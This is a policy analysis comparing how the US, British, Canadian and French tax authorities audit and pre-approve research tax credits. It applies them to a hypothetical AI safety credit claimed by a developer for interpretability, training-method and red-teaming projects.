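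The two results are consistent. Get Onbord won despite using familiar components, and calling its project AI did not help Beer Express. A dated research plan and a record of rejected alternatives would have given Beer Express much of what it lacked. A safety credit would be harder to litigate because the tribunal would also have to decide whether the work served safety, and many of the people best qualified to testify on that question work for AI companies.

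### How the IRS examines research credits

An American company claims the credit on Form 6765, which it files with its tax return. On older versions of the form, companies mainly reported totals, such as wages and supplies, so the IRS learned little about individual projects unless it opened an examination. A redesigned form has a section where the company states what it was trying to discover and how much it spent on each "business component", meaning the product, process, software or other item it was trying to create or improve. The IRS made this section optional for 2024 and 2025 and scheduled it to become compulsory for tax years beginning in 2026, with exceptions for smaller claimants.

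The IRS is stricter with companies that claim the credit by amending an old return. They must identify the business components and research activities when they file, or the IRS can reject the refund claim as incomplete.

The IRS generally has three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax, with no limit in cases of fraud. An examiner asks for project records and payroll data, interviews staff and often agrees with the company to study a sample of projects. The examiner can also ask an IRS engineer to judge the technical work. This gives the examiner an advantage over the HMRC officer in *Get Onbord*, although an engineer who knows factories or buildings may be no better prepared than that officer to assess an interpretability paper.

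Research activities qualify only if at least 80% of them form part of a process of experimentation. If a whole product fails this test, the company can apply it to a smaller part. For Project C, Matrix might fail the test on the whole red-teaming system because of the routine runs but pass on the attack generator alone.

A company that disagrees with the examiner can go to the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals and then to the US Tax Court, without paying the disputed tax first. It can also pay and sue for a refund in another federal court. The company normally has to prove that it qualifies. Federal law can shift the burden of proof to the IRS when a taxpayer has kept good records, cooperated and produced credible evidence, but corporations worth more than $7 million cannot use this rule. A large AI developer such as Matrix would therefore carry the burden throughout.

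The Tax Court's decision in *Phoenix Design Group v. Commissioner* (2024) shows how demanding this can be. The company designed mechanical, electrical, plumbing and fire protection systems for buildings. It argued that its engineers faced uncertainty because they did not know the right design at the start of a project. The court held that the company had to identify the information it lacked and show that it had investigated the gap, and that routine calculations from available data did not count as investigation. It refused the credits and upheld a 20% penalty on the underpaid tax.

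Matrix could run into the same problem with Project B if its engineers had mostly tried out different settings of a published training method.

### Who bears the uncertainty

Audit after the claim works well for companies with clear cases. HMRC did not check 83% of claims in 2023–24, so most claimants received their money without having to defend their research. HMRC points out that the system needs relatively few officials and does not delay the start of work. Auditors can also see the results of the research, which do not yet exist when an official rules on a plan.

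HMRC also acknowledges that some companies are unsure whether they will get the relief when they decide to invest, and that others submit bad claims in the hope that nobody will notice. Because HMRC checks few claims, a company with a bad claim loses little by trying if it is willing to risk a penalty. An honest company with a borderline project still has to keep records, pay advisers and perhaps set money aside in case it must repay the relief.

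If HMRC's 17% rate of checks applied to Matrix and half of all checks on Project B ended in refusal, Matrix would expect to lose 8.5% of the credit, before costs. Its risk is probably higher than that, even if it is honest, because tax authorities choose most audits by risk. Risk scoring should pick out a new kind of claim for a large sum with an obvious commercial benefit.

The savings from selective auditing would also be smaller for an AI safety credit. HMRC processes tens of thousands of research claims a year, most of them from small and medium-sized companies. A credit for AI safety research might attract far fewer claimants, and the largest developers would probably account for much of the money. A tax authority could then examine every large claim, which would remove the main advantage of leaving most claims unaudited. For the smaller claims, the British experience is a good reason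 to start random audits in the first year, since HMRC's estimate of its losses was far too low until it began them.

Even careful auditors would often decide too late to influence the research. If Matrix filed a return in 2028 claiming the credit for its 2027 work on Project B, the IRS could ordinarily challenge the claim until 2031, and a court case could take years more.

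## Asking the tax authority in advance: HMRC's assurance schemes

Some British companies can ask HMRC for advance assurance about a project before they claim. Full-claim assurance covers everything in a small company's first claim. Targeted assurance, which HMRC opened as a pilot in May 2026, settles one issue at a time and is open to a wider range of small and medium-sized companies. HMRC's own staff decide in both cases, and a company they turn down can still claim.

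### Full-claim assurance

HMRC has offered the older service since at least 2016. *Advance Assurance for Research and Development Relief* (2016), an HMRC blog post for tax agents, said that a specialist would confirm whether a company's projects qualified. HMRC would then allow claims for the first three accounting periods without further enquiries, and the company could use the approval to help it raise money.

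HMRC's *Apply for full claim advance assurance* sets out the current rules. To apply, a company must have a turnover below £2 million and fewer than 50 employees, and neither it nor any linked company can have claimed research relief before. It can apply before or after doing the research, as long as it has not yet claimed.

1. The company applies and names a contact who knows the research directly, such as a research manager.
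2. HMRC arranges a phone call about the research, including what was uncertain, how the team tried to resolve it and what the work cost. The call is usually short, but a complex case may need a longer discussion or a visit.
3. HMRC sends its decision by letter. An approval covers the company's first three accounting periods.
4. After the first claim, HMRC may check that it matches the application.

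The protection lasts only while the research stays consistent with the company's description. A company that HMRC turns down cannot appeal or apply again.

Very few companies use the service. In 2023–24, HMRC received about 80 applications, although roughly 11,500 companies were eligible. That is about 0.7%.

### Why so few companies applied

HMRC reported that most of the 110 written respondents to the 2025 consultation knew about the service, but few had used it. Those who had used it valued the early certainty and the lower risk of a check. The complaints were about long waits, inconsistent decisions and vague feedback. Many respondents also blamed the narrow eligibility rules for the low use, as did the accountancy firm BDO in *R&D Tax Reliefs* (2025). Those rules help explain why HMRC received so few applications overall, but not why more than 99% of eligible companies did not apply.

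Distrust is a better explanation. Some agents said their clients saw an application as an invitation for scrutiny. Members of the accountants' body ICAEW said much the same in its *R&D Tax Relief Advance Clearance Consultation* (2025). Some cited cases where HMRC had given assurance, but a new caseworker later interpreted the project differently and tried to reject the claim. These are anecdotes from advisers, but even a few such cases could put companies off, since the assurance is the main reason to apply.

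Other companies saw no need for assurance when HMRC checked few claims, or sought help only close to the filing deadline. The Chartered Institute of Taxation and the Association of Taxation Technicians reported that many claimants and advisers thought the time and cost outweighed the benefits, according to Tax Adviser's *R&D tax relief advance clearances* (2025).

The difference in expected relief also helps explain the low numbers. Suppose a small company expects £100,000 of relief from a borderline project, and an official who checked the claim would refuse it half the time. If the company claims without asking, it can expect £91,500 at HMRC's 17% rate of checks. If it asks first, an official always checks, and the company can expect only £50,000 if it drops the claim whenever the answer is no.

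This calculation leaves out penalties, advisers' fees and the value of knowing early, and HMRC is more likely to check a claim that looks risky. Even so, a company that cared only about the money would often do better to claim without seeking assurance. If HMRC checked every claim, the company could expect £50,000 either way and would do better to find out whether HMRC would accept the claim before spending anything. Companies would therefore have more reason to seek assurance for an AI safety credit if officials examined every large claim.

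### Three points at which a company could ask

In the consultation, HMRC proposed three new services.

| Option | Timing | What HMRC would offer | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before the research starts, or soon after | An informal discussion that gives limited certainty | Growing and high-potential companies that chose to |
| B | During the work, before the claim | A binding decision on the whole claim | All companies in specified sectors, as a requirement |
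| C | After the claim, before payment | Checks that HMRC would otherwise make after payment | Growing and high-potential companies that chose to |

Most respondents preferred the timing of Option B, because by then a company knows what its project involved and can still correct a mistake before claiming. They generally wanted assurance to be voluntary or required only for risky claims. Larger businesses and those with complex or expensive projects saw some value in Option A, which would help them plan and budget. Many smaller companies expected their projects to change too much for an early discussion to be useful.

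Option C was the least popular. In the consultation document, HMRC said that a company whose claim it had checked before payment could be certain of keeping the money. But at a meeting with tax advisers and industry representatives that May, officials said they could not rule out "discovery", the power HMRC used against Realbuzz to reopen a past claim (HMRC, *Research and Development Communication Forum Minutes*, 2025).

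The Chartered Institute of Taxation and the Association of Taxation Technicians found none of the three options particularly attractive. The Association wanted the government to consider reviewing every claim before payment, and argued that the savings from reduced fraud could cover the cost.

The respondents' preferred timing has a drawback for a credit meant to encourage new research. Under Option B, a company would already have decided to build Project A, the interpretability tool, before HMRC ruled on it. The ruling could still influence whether the company continued the project for a second year.

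### Who would come forward

HMRC expects voluntary assurance to attract companies that believe their research is genuine but worry that an official might disagree. It doesn't expect to reach poorly informed companies, which make more mistakes and are less likely to hear about the service, or people who knowingly submit abusive claims, who have good reason to avoid it. HMRC concluded that a wholly voluntary service "would not materially reduce non-compliance". It could even increase non-compliance, because staff reviewing applications from careful companies would have less time to investigate risky claims.

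HMRC did not compare applicants with other claimants to support this, and 80 applications a year would provide little data for doing so. But the reasoning is sound, and HMRC does not overstate it. It accepts that voluntary assurance should prevent some honest mistakes, for example by companies that suspect their adviser is unreliable.

The argument matters less for borderline claims. A voluntary service should attract a company with honest doubts about Project A, provided that audits are common enough to make asking worthwhile. The service could therefore settle many borderline claims but do little to reduce the overall error rate. HMRC would still need audits to deal with the companies that never asked.

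### The case for making assurance compulsory

If companies in a risky group had to obtain assurance before they could make a valid claim, deliberate abusers in that group could not avoid being checked, and some might decide not to make bad claims. HMRC said it lacked the staff and expertise to assess everyone in advance, and proposed that legislation select companies by factors such as sector, size and past compliance. Some respondents accepted mandatory assurance for first-time claimants and for sectors with a poor record. Some ICAEW members suggested adding companies whose earlier claims had needed large corrections.

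Respondents' main objections to compulsion were extra cost and complexity, and the risk of deterring companies with legitimate claims. It would also be hard to pick the right companies. ICAEW members said that when HMRC had used official industry codes to choose businesses for scrutiny, it had often chosen the wrong ones. The Association of Taxation Technicians feared a two-tier system, though it conceded that the level of fraud might justify compulsion in high-risk sectors. The Chartered Institute of Taxation asked what compulsion would add, since HMRC already learns about new claimants from the claim notification form and can contact them.

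The Institute also doubted that one system could both help honest companies and catch dishonest ones. ICAEW similarly said that if the same team ran a compulsory service and a voluntary one, companies would probably see the voluntary service as an early audit. A compulsory service would also need an appeals process, as HMRC told the forum in May 2025, because a company could no longer claim after a refusal.

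Some of these objections would matter less for an AI safety credit. If every claimant had to seek approval, officials would not need to pick out risky sectors, and there might be few enough claimants to make this practical. But the cost of applying, which is minor for Matrix with $1 million at stake on each project, could still discourage a small company with a few months of research to claim for. The law could exempt small claims from pre-approval and rely on random audits instead.

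### The targeted pilot

HMRC chose a voluntary service. The pilot opened on 18 May 2026 and will run for 12 months, free of charge. Under the rules in HMRC's *Apply for targeted advance assurance on up to 2 areas*, a company can ask about four issues:

- whether a project meets the tax definition of research
- whether overseas spending qualifies
- whether the company can claim when one company contracts work to another
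- whether the company is exempt from a cap based on its payroll taxes

A company can make two applications, each covering one issue on one project. HMRC's guidance appears to allow the second to cover a different project, although ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update* says both must concern the same project. The company must not have already claimed for the period, and must not have an open enquiry into a corporation tax return. The enquiry condition excludes a company whose previous claim HMRC is still checking, although it has more reason than most to want an answer about its next claim.

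HMRC aims to decide within 40 calendar days and may pause new applications to keep the service running on time. Applicants cannot appeal because the service has no basis in statute, as ICAEW's *New targeted advance assurance service for R&D launched* (2026) explains.

The pilot does little about the complaint that HMRC's staff do not understand the science. At the 2025 forum, members asked whether a third party might make the decisions, or whether HMRC could involve the government's science department. Officials said HMRC would run the service itself. HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026), from two months before the launch, record that caseworkers "are not held out to be competent professionals" and that HMRC was not considering a specialist review for audits involving complex science because it thought this would be a disproportionate use of resources.

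Someone at the same meeting said caseworkers auditing software claims were waiting three to four months for help from HMRC's in-house technology staff. HMRC acknowledged that this team had limited capacity. If pilot applications about software needed the same staff, HMRC would struggle to answer within 40 days.

Doug Reid, tax director at the research tax consultancy ABGi, said in ABGi's *HMRC's Targeted Advance Assurance Pilot* that the service looked like "a narrow compliance exercise". He thought it would be useful only if HMRC processed applications quickly and with technical consistency.

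As of early December 2026, HMRC does not appear to have published any results. It wants to learn how many companies apply, which issues they most want settled and how many staff the service needs. It is also surveying applicants and offering them a follow-up call. That should show whether applicants found the service useful, but not why other companies did not apply or whether HMRC's technical decisions were right. To test the decisions, HMRC could give a sample of applications to independent specialists and compare their answers with its own.

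### Project A on HMRC's form

Suppose a British company with 30 employees and a turnover of £1.5 million builds Project A instead of Matrix. It has never claimed research relief, so it can choose either service, but HMRC's *Check if you can apply for advance assurance* says it cannot use both for the same period or project.

In the pilot, the company would ask HMRC whether its project meets the definition of research. *HMRC launches targeted advance assurance pilot for R&D claims*, by the accountancy firm Azets, lists the main contents of an application: a project summary, the advance the company is seeking, the scientific or technological uncertainty and the forecast costs. The company could write that existing tools cannot reliably detect deception from a model's internal computations, and that it plans to train models to deceive and test its own tool on them. It would also give details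 of its competent professional, presumably its lead researcher, and say what types of records it keeps.

The form does not accept attachments, so the caseworker would read the company's claim that existing tools fall short without seeing the research plan, the rejected alternatives or any test results. HMRC may ask questions, but otherwise its decision depends heavily on how well the company writes. A skilled adviser could make routine work sound uncertain, and a good researcher might describe a difficult problem too briefly.

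Full-claim assurance would probably suit this company better than the pilot. The researcher could explain the work by phone, and the official could ask what else the tool was for. Approval would also cover the costs and last for three accounting periods. Approval under the pilot would settle only whether the project was research, so HMRC could still question the wages claimed for it. The pilot's main advantages are that it has a 40-day target and accepts companies that have claimed before.

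Neither service assesses whether the tool serves safety, because ordinary research relief does not depend on that. For a safety credit, HMRC would have to add the question and find somebody able to answer it. It would also have to decide how far an approval covered later uses of the tool. If the company's engineers spent the second year using the finished tool to speed up ordinary training, the work would no longer match the description HMRC had approved.

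### Why a large AI developer could not apply

Matrix is too large for either service. According to KPMG's *UK* (2026), applicants to the pilot must have fewer than 500 employees and either a turnover below €100 million or assets below €86 million. Matrix has $1 billion of income before tax, so its turnover is far above the limit, and its assets almost certainly are too. It would be ineligible even with only 100 employees. Full-claim assurance has much lower size limits than the pilot.

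Large companies can instead talk to HMRC informally. Many have a customer compliance manager, an HMRC official who deals with their tax affairs. HMRC's *CIRD80370*, a page of its staff manual, encourages early contact and lets companies ask to discuss a claim with a research specialist. According to Tax Journal's *New HMRC guidance for large businesses making R&D claims*, the manager may accept a few bullet points about a project if the company has discussed it with HMRC in a meeting before filing. Matrix could save some paperwork this way and learn early about any doubts HMRC had, but it would not have formal assurance.

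HMRC does offer binding decisions for very large investments. Its Advance Tax Certainty Service opened on 1 July 2026. HMRC's *Advance Tax Certainty Service* requires a project to have at least £1 billion of qualifying expenditure in Britain over its lifetime, where "qualifying" refers to the service's own entry test, not to research relief. *HMRC's new Advance Tax Certainty Service* (2026), by the law firm DWF, says that a clearance can cover corporation tax and lasts up to five years. Even ten years of Matrix's $40 million safety budget would fall far short of the minimum.

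A fee might make it easier to open assurance to large developers. Most respondents to the 2025 consultation strongly opposed charging, mainly because it would disadvantage smaller businesses. A minority saw a case for optional fees on complex or high-value claims if companies got faster or binding answers in return. A client of one ICAEW member paid $10,000 for certainty about the tax on a large American investment. A fee of that size would be 1% of the $1 million credit Matrix hopes to receive for Project A. The money could pay for more staff, but HMRC would still have to recruit people able to judge an interpretability tool.

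## A tax authority with its own scientists: Canada

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) employs scientists and engineers, called research and technology advisors, to decide whether a company's work was research. HMRC, by contrast, does not claim that its caseworkers are competent to judge science. The CRA also has financial reviewers, who check what the work cost. Since April 2026, smaller companies have been able to ask an advisor for a decision before a project starts.

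The advisors work on the Scientific Research and Experimental Development (SR&ED) programme. In the year to March 2026, companies filed 24,160 claims and the agency allowed C$4.6 billion in credits, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Annual program statistics*. Software development accounted for 42.6% of the credits, up from 35.7% four years earlier, so the agency already judges a lot of computing work. According to the law firm Miller Thomson, the programme's highest credit is 35% of up to C$6 million of spending a year, paid in cash if the company owes no tax.

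### Who judges what

According to the Canada Revenue Agency's guide for claimants, *The SR&ED Review Process* (2025), the advisor writes a report on whether the work in each project is eligible, and the financial reviewer then uses that report to adjust the costs. If the agency doubts only the costs, it can review the claim without the advisor.

A safety credit would need much the same arrangement for the research and spending questions. Suppose a financial reviewer finds computing bills for Project C, Matrix's automated red-teaming system, that could be for either building the tool or running it. The reviewer can ask the advisor on the same file rather than interpret another agency's certificate. Advisors also have the legal power to enter business premises, examine records and require staff to answer questions, which a technical agency would probably lack.

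The Canada Revenue Agency's *Claim Review Manual for Research and Technology Advisors* lists a basic training course, a three-day course on eligibility with case studies, and one-day courses on subjects such as evidence and report writing. These courses teach advisors how to apply the tax test, so their scientific knowledge has to come from elsewhere. No advisor can know every field, but an advisor can consult a manager and then refer a question to a colleague or an outside consultant. The agency also has national specialists for particular technology sectors.

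The tax authority has sought outside help with software claims before. In a 1999 case, the Tax Court of Canada described a report that the authority's appeals division had commissioned from S. Matwin, who taught computer science. Matwin found that one component of the software system, which transmitted data, was an advance, and recommended leaving the eligible share of the work at 20%.

### The test an advisor applies

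Canada's Income Tax Act requires a systematic investigation, by experiment or analysis, that aims to advance scientific knowledge or technology. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Guidelines on the eligibility of work for scientific research and experimental development* (2021) divide this into a "why" and a "how". To meet the "why" requirement, the company must have been trying to resolve an uncertainty that available knowledge could not resolve. To meet the "how" requirement, it must have formed a hypothesis, tested it, drawn conclusions and kept evidence as it worked. A project can fail to reach its goal and still meet both requirements.

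Judges use an older list of five questions from *Northwest Hydraulic*, a 1998 case:

1. Was there a technological uncertainty that routine engineering could not remove?
2. Did the company form hypotheses aimed at reducing that uncertainty?
3. Did it follow the scientific method in testing and revising them?
4. Did the work lead to a technological advance?
5. Did the company keep a detailed record as it went along?

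The Federal Court of Appeal applied these criteria again in *National R&D* in 2022. *Did the CRA shred its old SR&ED policy on eligibility of work* (2022), by the Canadian law firm Torys, argues that the agency's two requirements merely reword the criteria, turning the first question into the "why" and the rest into the "how". The fourth question sounds stricter than the agency's guidelines, but courts have accepted that ruling out possible solutions can itself advance knowledge.

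In the test, available knowledge means what the company already knows plus what it could reasonably find in public. If a rival laboratory had secretly solved the problem behind Project A, Matrix's interpretability tool, Matrix's own work could still qualify. This makes the advisor's job easier, because the advisor doesn't have to guess what other laboratories have kept secret.

The new knowledge must also be conceptual, such as a theory or a model that predicts something, and not just data or measurements. A red-teaming run that produces only a list of successful attacks might therefore fail, while an experiment to find out why those attacks work could pass. The Act also excludes routine testing, but it allows testing that directly supports eligible research. Under the guidelines, companies should look at why they did the work. Tests that Matrix runs before every release would be routine,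 even if its researchers later found the results useful.

The Canadian definition excludes research in the social sciences and humanities, so some of the eight fields in Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal, governance in particular, would fit it badly. A legislature that copied the definition for a safety credit would have to decide whether to leave such work out.

### From selection to the Tax Court

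The CRA scores every claim for risk and selects some for review, along with a random sample. Once it has selected a claim, the company cannot withdraw it. According to the agency's guide, a review usually goes as follows:

1. A reviewer phones the company, explains which projects and issues are in question, and follows up with a letter. The company generally has 30 days to send any information that the reviewers need before they meet.
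2. The reviewers interview the people who did or supervised the work. They also look at dated evidence, which for software might include the log of changes to the code. Most meetings take place by video, and site visits are now exceptional.
3. The reviewers explain their preliminary findings, at the end of the meeting if they can. If they want to change the claim, they send a proposal with the advisor's eligibility report attached.
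4. The company generally has 30 days to respond with new information. The reviewers must explain in writing whether it changes their minds.
5. The agency issues its assessment. The company then has 90 days to object, which sends the file to the agency's Appeals Division, and can go on to the Tax Court.

A company therefore sees a scientist's written reasons while it can still respond to them. If an advisor wrote that Project B was a minor variation on a published training method, Matrix could reply with the experiments in which the published method had failed.

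Getting a second scientist to look at the project is harder. Before the assessment, a company can complain to the reviewers' managers and then ask for an administrative review. But the administrative review only checks that the reviewers followed the law and the agency's procedures, and does not send the project to different reviewers.

The advisor can find that all, some or none of the work is eligible. If the company cannot supply enough evidence for the advisor to judge, the result is recorded separately as "unsubstantiated". A safety credit could copy this category, which would show whether companies were losing money because of weak research or poor records. The manual also forbids advisors to negotiate eligibility, so an advisor should not offer to accept half of Project B to end a dispute.

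The agency aims to finish reviews of refundable claims within 180 days. In 2025–26 it met its target for 92.5% of them, a figure that includes claims selected for its advisory service. It has no such target for non-refundable claims, which a developer of Matrix's size would probably make.

### What the figures leave out

In 2025–26 the CRA accepted 90% of claims as filed, accepted 6% after changes and denied 4%. These shares have barely changed in five years. By value, the agency allowed about 94% of the credits companies claimed.

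The 90% figure is easy to misread because, in the Canada Revenue Agency's manual, accepting work as filed means that the agency "has neither confirmed nor refuted" its eligibility. Most of these claims were probably accepted on a risk score, without any advisor studying the research. The annual statistics do not show how many claims advisors reviewed or how often reviewers of the random sample found mistakes, so they cannot establish whether Canada's scientists let through fewer bad claims than HMRC's caseworkers do.

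There is also little evidence on whether two advisors would reach the same answer. The manual defines consistency as following similar procedures in similar circumstances to uncover the same facts. Two advisors could meet this standard on Project B and still disagree about whether the facts amounted to research. The CRA has a quality assurance programme, but it does not appear to have published a test in which two advisors judged the same files independently.

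Claimants have complained about inconsistency for years. In a 2002 survey for the agency, then called the CCRA, about 61% of respondents said reviews had become more consistent, and about 81% of those who answered online said they had been treated fairly (CCRA 2002). Ten years later, the Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsman (2012), which handles complaints about the agency's service, heard much discontent about fairness but had few formal complaints to test it against.

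BetaKit's *How the CRA is supporting innovation through SR&ED during COVID-19* later reported that, after review, 85% of companies in the Prairies kept more than half of their credits, compared with 57% in the Ontario Centre region. The article acknowledged that there might be an innocent explanation. Different industries or different methods of selecting claims could each produce such a gap. The CRA now assigns files nationally, so an advisor in Alberta may review a company in Toronto. This should make a company's location matter less, though its result could still depend on which advisor it gets.

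### When judges disagreed with the reviewers

In three cases since 2021 about software and control systems, the Tax Court allowed at least some of the work that the CRA had refused. None concerned AI, but they show how even specialists can get a technical judgment wrong.

Allegro Wireless developed software that let its clients exchange data with field workers' hand-held devices. The company and the government both called expert witnesses. According to Gowling WLG's *Tax Court Affirms That Expert Witnesses Need To Know The Business* (2021), the judge accepted the government's two witnesses as experts in their field but gave their reports no weight. Neither had known that the software had to work across many different devices and operating systems. The judge relied only on the company's expert. The result was about C$958,000 of eligible spending over two years, according to the Tax Court of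 Canada's *Allegro Wireless Canada Inc. c. Sa Majesté la Reine* (2021).

In the next case, the CRA's advisor was the government's only witness. DAZZM, which makes software for corporate IT departments, had combined four common web-programming tools and found that the product ran far too slowly. According to the Tax Court of Canada's *DAZZM Inc. c. Sa Majesté le Roi* (2024), the team built its own diagnostic tools and rewrote parts of the code. This cut the delay from 1,300 milliseconds to 692, but DAZZM needed less than 300 and eventually abandoned the new version.

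The government argued that the work was debugging and optimisation, using tools that millions of people already used. DAZZM's founder, a computer engineer with more than 30 years' experience, testified that the team had searched public sources and found no solution. The judge sided with the company. According to *Court Case Clarifies SR&ED Eligibility Criteria for IT Development Projects* (2025), by the tax consultancy Ryan, the judge looked at the project as a whole and found that the familiar tools behaved unpredictably in combination. The dispute over that work concerned C$208,853. As the hearing opened, the government also dropped its objection to another C$61,314 of spending, which the CRA had refused just over four years earlier.

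The agency's guidance calls this kind of problem "system uncertainty". This category would help many AI safety projects, because they often combine existing models and published code. But a company cannot rely on it for every difficult piece of software, as the Tax Court of Canada's decision in *Willowglen Systems Inc. v. His Majesty the King* (2026) shows.

Willowglen had claimed for two projects. The first rebuilt an obsolete control-room system to run in a web browser and handle up to four million data points at once. The company missed that target, and its engineer knew of no system that had met it, but the judge found only routine engineering and refused C$1.29 million of spending. The second project was a driverless-train control box that had to meet the highest level of an international safety scale. Willowglen had no guidance on making all the functions work together at that level,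 and changes to one part kept forcing changes to others. The judge allowed C$495,136 for this project.

The train box qualified because the safety requirement created a technical problem that standard methods could not solve, not simply because it made trains safer. Project B could qualify for the same reason if Matrix showed that known methods reduced harmful answers only by making the model refuse harmless requests too, and that its team had to find a way to avoid this.

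Three cases can't establish how often advisors are wrong, since companies are most likely to fight over close calls, but they show that general expertise is not enough if a reviewer misses an important fact about the project. A long interview with the engineers might have prevented the problem in *Allegro Wireless* more cheaply than a better-qualified expert.

These cases also took many years. Willowglen's tax year ended in July 2014, and the judgment came in January 2026. Canadian Lawyer reported that in December 2025 the court decided an appeal by Tuna Temple, a fish processor, about tax years from 2005 to 2009. After a similar delay, a decision on today's AI research would come many model generations too late to affect anyone's plans.

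### Approval before the work starts

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) opened its pre-claim approval process on 1 April 2026, after consulting claimants and industry associations. Earlier CRA research had found that the agency's advisory service for first-time claimants began only after they had filed, which was too late to give them all the help they needed.

A company can apply if its gross business income is below C$25 million and it is in good standing with the Canada Revenue Agency. The agency's *Infographic* (2026) says that a company can submit up to three planned projects and that an approval lasts for up to three years.

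The application is more demanding than the one for HMRC's targeted pilot. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Complete your application* allows the company 500 words to explain the uncertainty, 700 to show that existing knowledge cannot resolve it and 900 to describe the planned experiments. The company must also upload supporting documents, such as a project plan, technical papers or the results of early trials. HMRC's form does not accept attachments.

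The agency then assigns an advisor. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *After you apply*, every new claimant must attend a meeting, which should last two to five hours, but the advisor decides whether to meet an established claimant. Within eight weeks of receiving a complete application, the advisor sends a written decision with reasons.

If the 30-person company from the previous section were based in Canada, planned to spend C$1 million on Project A, and qualified for the 35% rate, C$350,000 would depend on the decision. The advisor could read its research plan, ask its lead researcher why existing tools could not detect deception, and question the planned tests. This would be a much better basis for a decision than a short form, although the advisor would still be judging work nobody had done yet.

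A company cannot appeal a refusal. It can change the project and apply again, or do the work anyway and file an ordinary claim. It would at least know the advisor's objections before spending the money, and could collect evidence to answer them.

Approval covers the planned research but not its cost, so the agency can still check the wages and other spending. It promises to do this in 90 days instead of 180 for a refundable claim if it has approved every project in the claim. If any of those projects has changed materially since approval, the 180-day timetable applies to the whole claim, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *After you claim*. Miller Thomson warns companies to treat approval as a planning tool, not a guarantee.

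Three years is a long time for an AI project. The agency encourages companies to contact their advisor if they make material changes, but the field can also change while the project stays the same. If another laboratory published a good solution to Project A's problem after six months, the company's later work might no longer involve any real uncertainty. A safety credit could require the advisor to review the project each year, but this would reduce the certainty that approval is meant to provide.

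As of early December 2026, the CRA does not appear to have published figures on applications, approvals or waiting times. It was still running introductory webinars in September, according to VentureLabs' *SR&ED Pre-claim Approval*. Companies with doubtful projects may choose not to apply for pre-claim approval for the same reason as in Britain, since the CRA accepts nine claims in ten as filed.

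The income limit excludes the companies that would matter most for an AI safety credit. Businesses with more than C$250 million of income make 3% of SR&ED claims but receive 22% of the credits. Matrix is far above the limit, so it would have to claim first and wait to see whether the claim is reviewed.

### Expertise without a second job

The main argument for the Canadian model is that advisors build expertise without taking on other duties towards the companies they judge. They do not test AI models for dangerous abilities, write safety standards or depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its systems. Tax confidentiality also protects what they learn, so Matrix could show an advisor unpublished research without handing it to a body that might later regulate its models.

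But the agency also expects advisors to protect public money, make sure companies get everything they are entitled to, and teach newcomers how to claim. It advertises "a direct relationship" with an advisor as one of the benefits of pre-claim approval. An advisor who spends five hours improving a company's understanding of the rules, and then approves its project, may be reluctant to find fault with it two years later. Giving any later review to a different advisor would reduce this risk. Advisors can also be drawn towards the government's side. In *DAZZM*, the advisor who had reviewed the claim defended the refusal in court as the government's witness.

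The claim about expertise is partly right. Advisors who review many tax credit claims should become good at spotting routine work described in technical language, and at asking for evidence that would settle whether the work qualifies. But the software category covers everything from office programs to AI, and the CRA does not publish separate figures for AI. Its large software caseload therefore does not prove that it has staff who could assess research at a leading AI developer.

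For Project B, a capable computer scientist without a background in AI safety could probably judge much of the research question. The advisor could ask Matrix which published methods its engineers had tried, what went wrong and what they expected each experiment to show. The hardest part would be checking Matrix's claim that no public method would have worked. AI research moves quickly, so a generalist could easily miss a recent paper. They could also fail to see that a method with a different name did the same thing.

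A generalist would find the safety question much harder, and nothing in the SR&ED test prepares an advisor for it. The advisor would need to know which evaluations to trust and which comparisons Matrix had left out.

The CRA could hire a few AI safety specialists, which might be enough if a safety credit attracted only a few dozen large claims. It would have to compete with AI companies for them and keep their knowledge up to date once they had left research. Alternatively, the advisor could decide whether Project B was research and ask an outside consultant whether it served safety. Canada's AI safety institute might be able to supply one. But the CRA would then rely on an outside body for the most disputed part of the decision, and would have to check whether that body had ties to Matrix.

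## Rulings by a research ministry or agency: France, with Germany and Australia

French companies can ask the research ministry, instead of the tax authority, whether a project counts as research. If the ministry says yes, the tax authority has to accept the answer. If nobody replies within three months, the project is treated as approved. Germany and Australia require every claimant to go through a technical agency.

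The French research credit pays 30% of the first €100 million that a company spends on research each year and 5% of anything above that. The research ministry's statistics for 2023 show that 29,720 companies declared €27 billion of eligible spending and earned €7.8 billion in credits (MESRE-DGRI, *Le CIR en 2023*, 2025). Those totals include two smaller credits, for innovation and for textile and clothing collections, but the research credit accounts for 93% of the money.

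The technical test is close to Canada's. French guidance adds that the results should carry over to similar problems.

Suppose Matrix has a French laboratory that spends €4 million on Project A, the interpretability tool. If Matrix's French research costs less than €100 million in total, the tax credit for the project is €1.2 million. If Matrix has already passed that threshold, the credit is only €200,000. Matrix could ask for a ruling in either case, because the standard French procedure has no size limit, unlike the British and Canadian ones.

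### Two routes to a rescrit

A rescrit is a formal ruling on a taxpayer's facts that binds the tax authority. Article L. 80 B of the French tax procedure code gives taxpayers two ways to get one for the research credit, in paragraphs 3° and 3° bis.

| | Through the tax authority (3°) | Directly to the scientists (3° bis) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the request | The company's tax office | The research ministry's regional office, or the National Research Agency (ANR) |
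| Who judges the science | The tax authority, which can consult the ministry or the ANR | The ministry or the ANR |
| Time limit for a reply | Three months | Three months |
| Can it also approve an amount of spending? | Yes, for very small companies | No |
| Can the company have it revised if the project changes? | Yes | No |

Under the first route, if the tax authority consults the ministry, a favourable opinion on the science is binding. The tax authority can then refuse only for another reason, such as the work taking place outside Europe. This rule comes from BOFiP's *SJ* (2016), an older edition of the tax authority's official bulletin. But the tax authority decides whether to consult anyone.

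On the second route, the ministry or the ANR answers only the scientific question. The company can add a question about a tax rule, which the tax authority answers in a joint reply. The company must choose one route, because sending the same request through several at once can void it.

On the direct route, under the 2015 edition of the bulletin, BOFiP's *SJ* (2015), the ministry's approval binds the tax authority only if the ministry also notifies the tax office within the three months. But if the ministry doesn't reply within three months, that counts as a binding approval. Read literally, these rules could leave a company worse off with a favourable letter that the ministry forgot to forward than with no reply.

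In an older question recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament complained that the agencies' opinions did not settle which spending counted, and wanted one clear procedure, especially for small companies. But the separation leaves each question with the officials best equipped to answer it.

### Following one request

If Matrix wants a rescrit for Project A, the process goes roughly as follows.

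1. Matrix describes a single research operation. Projects B and C would each need a separate request.
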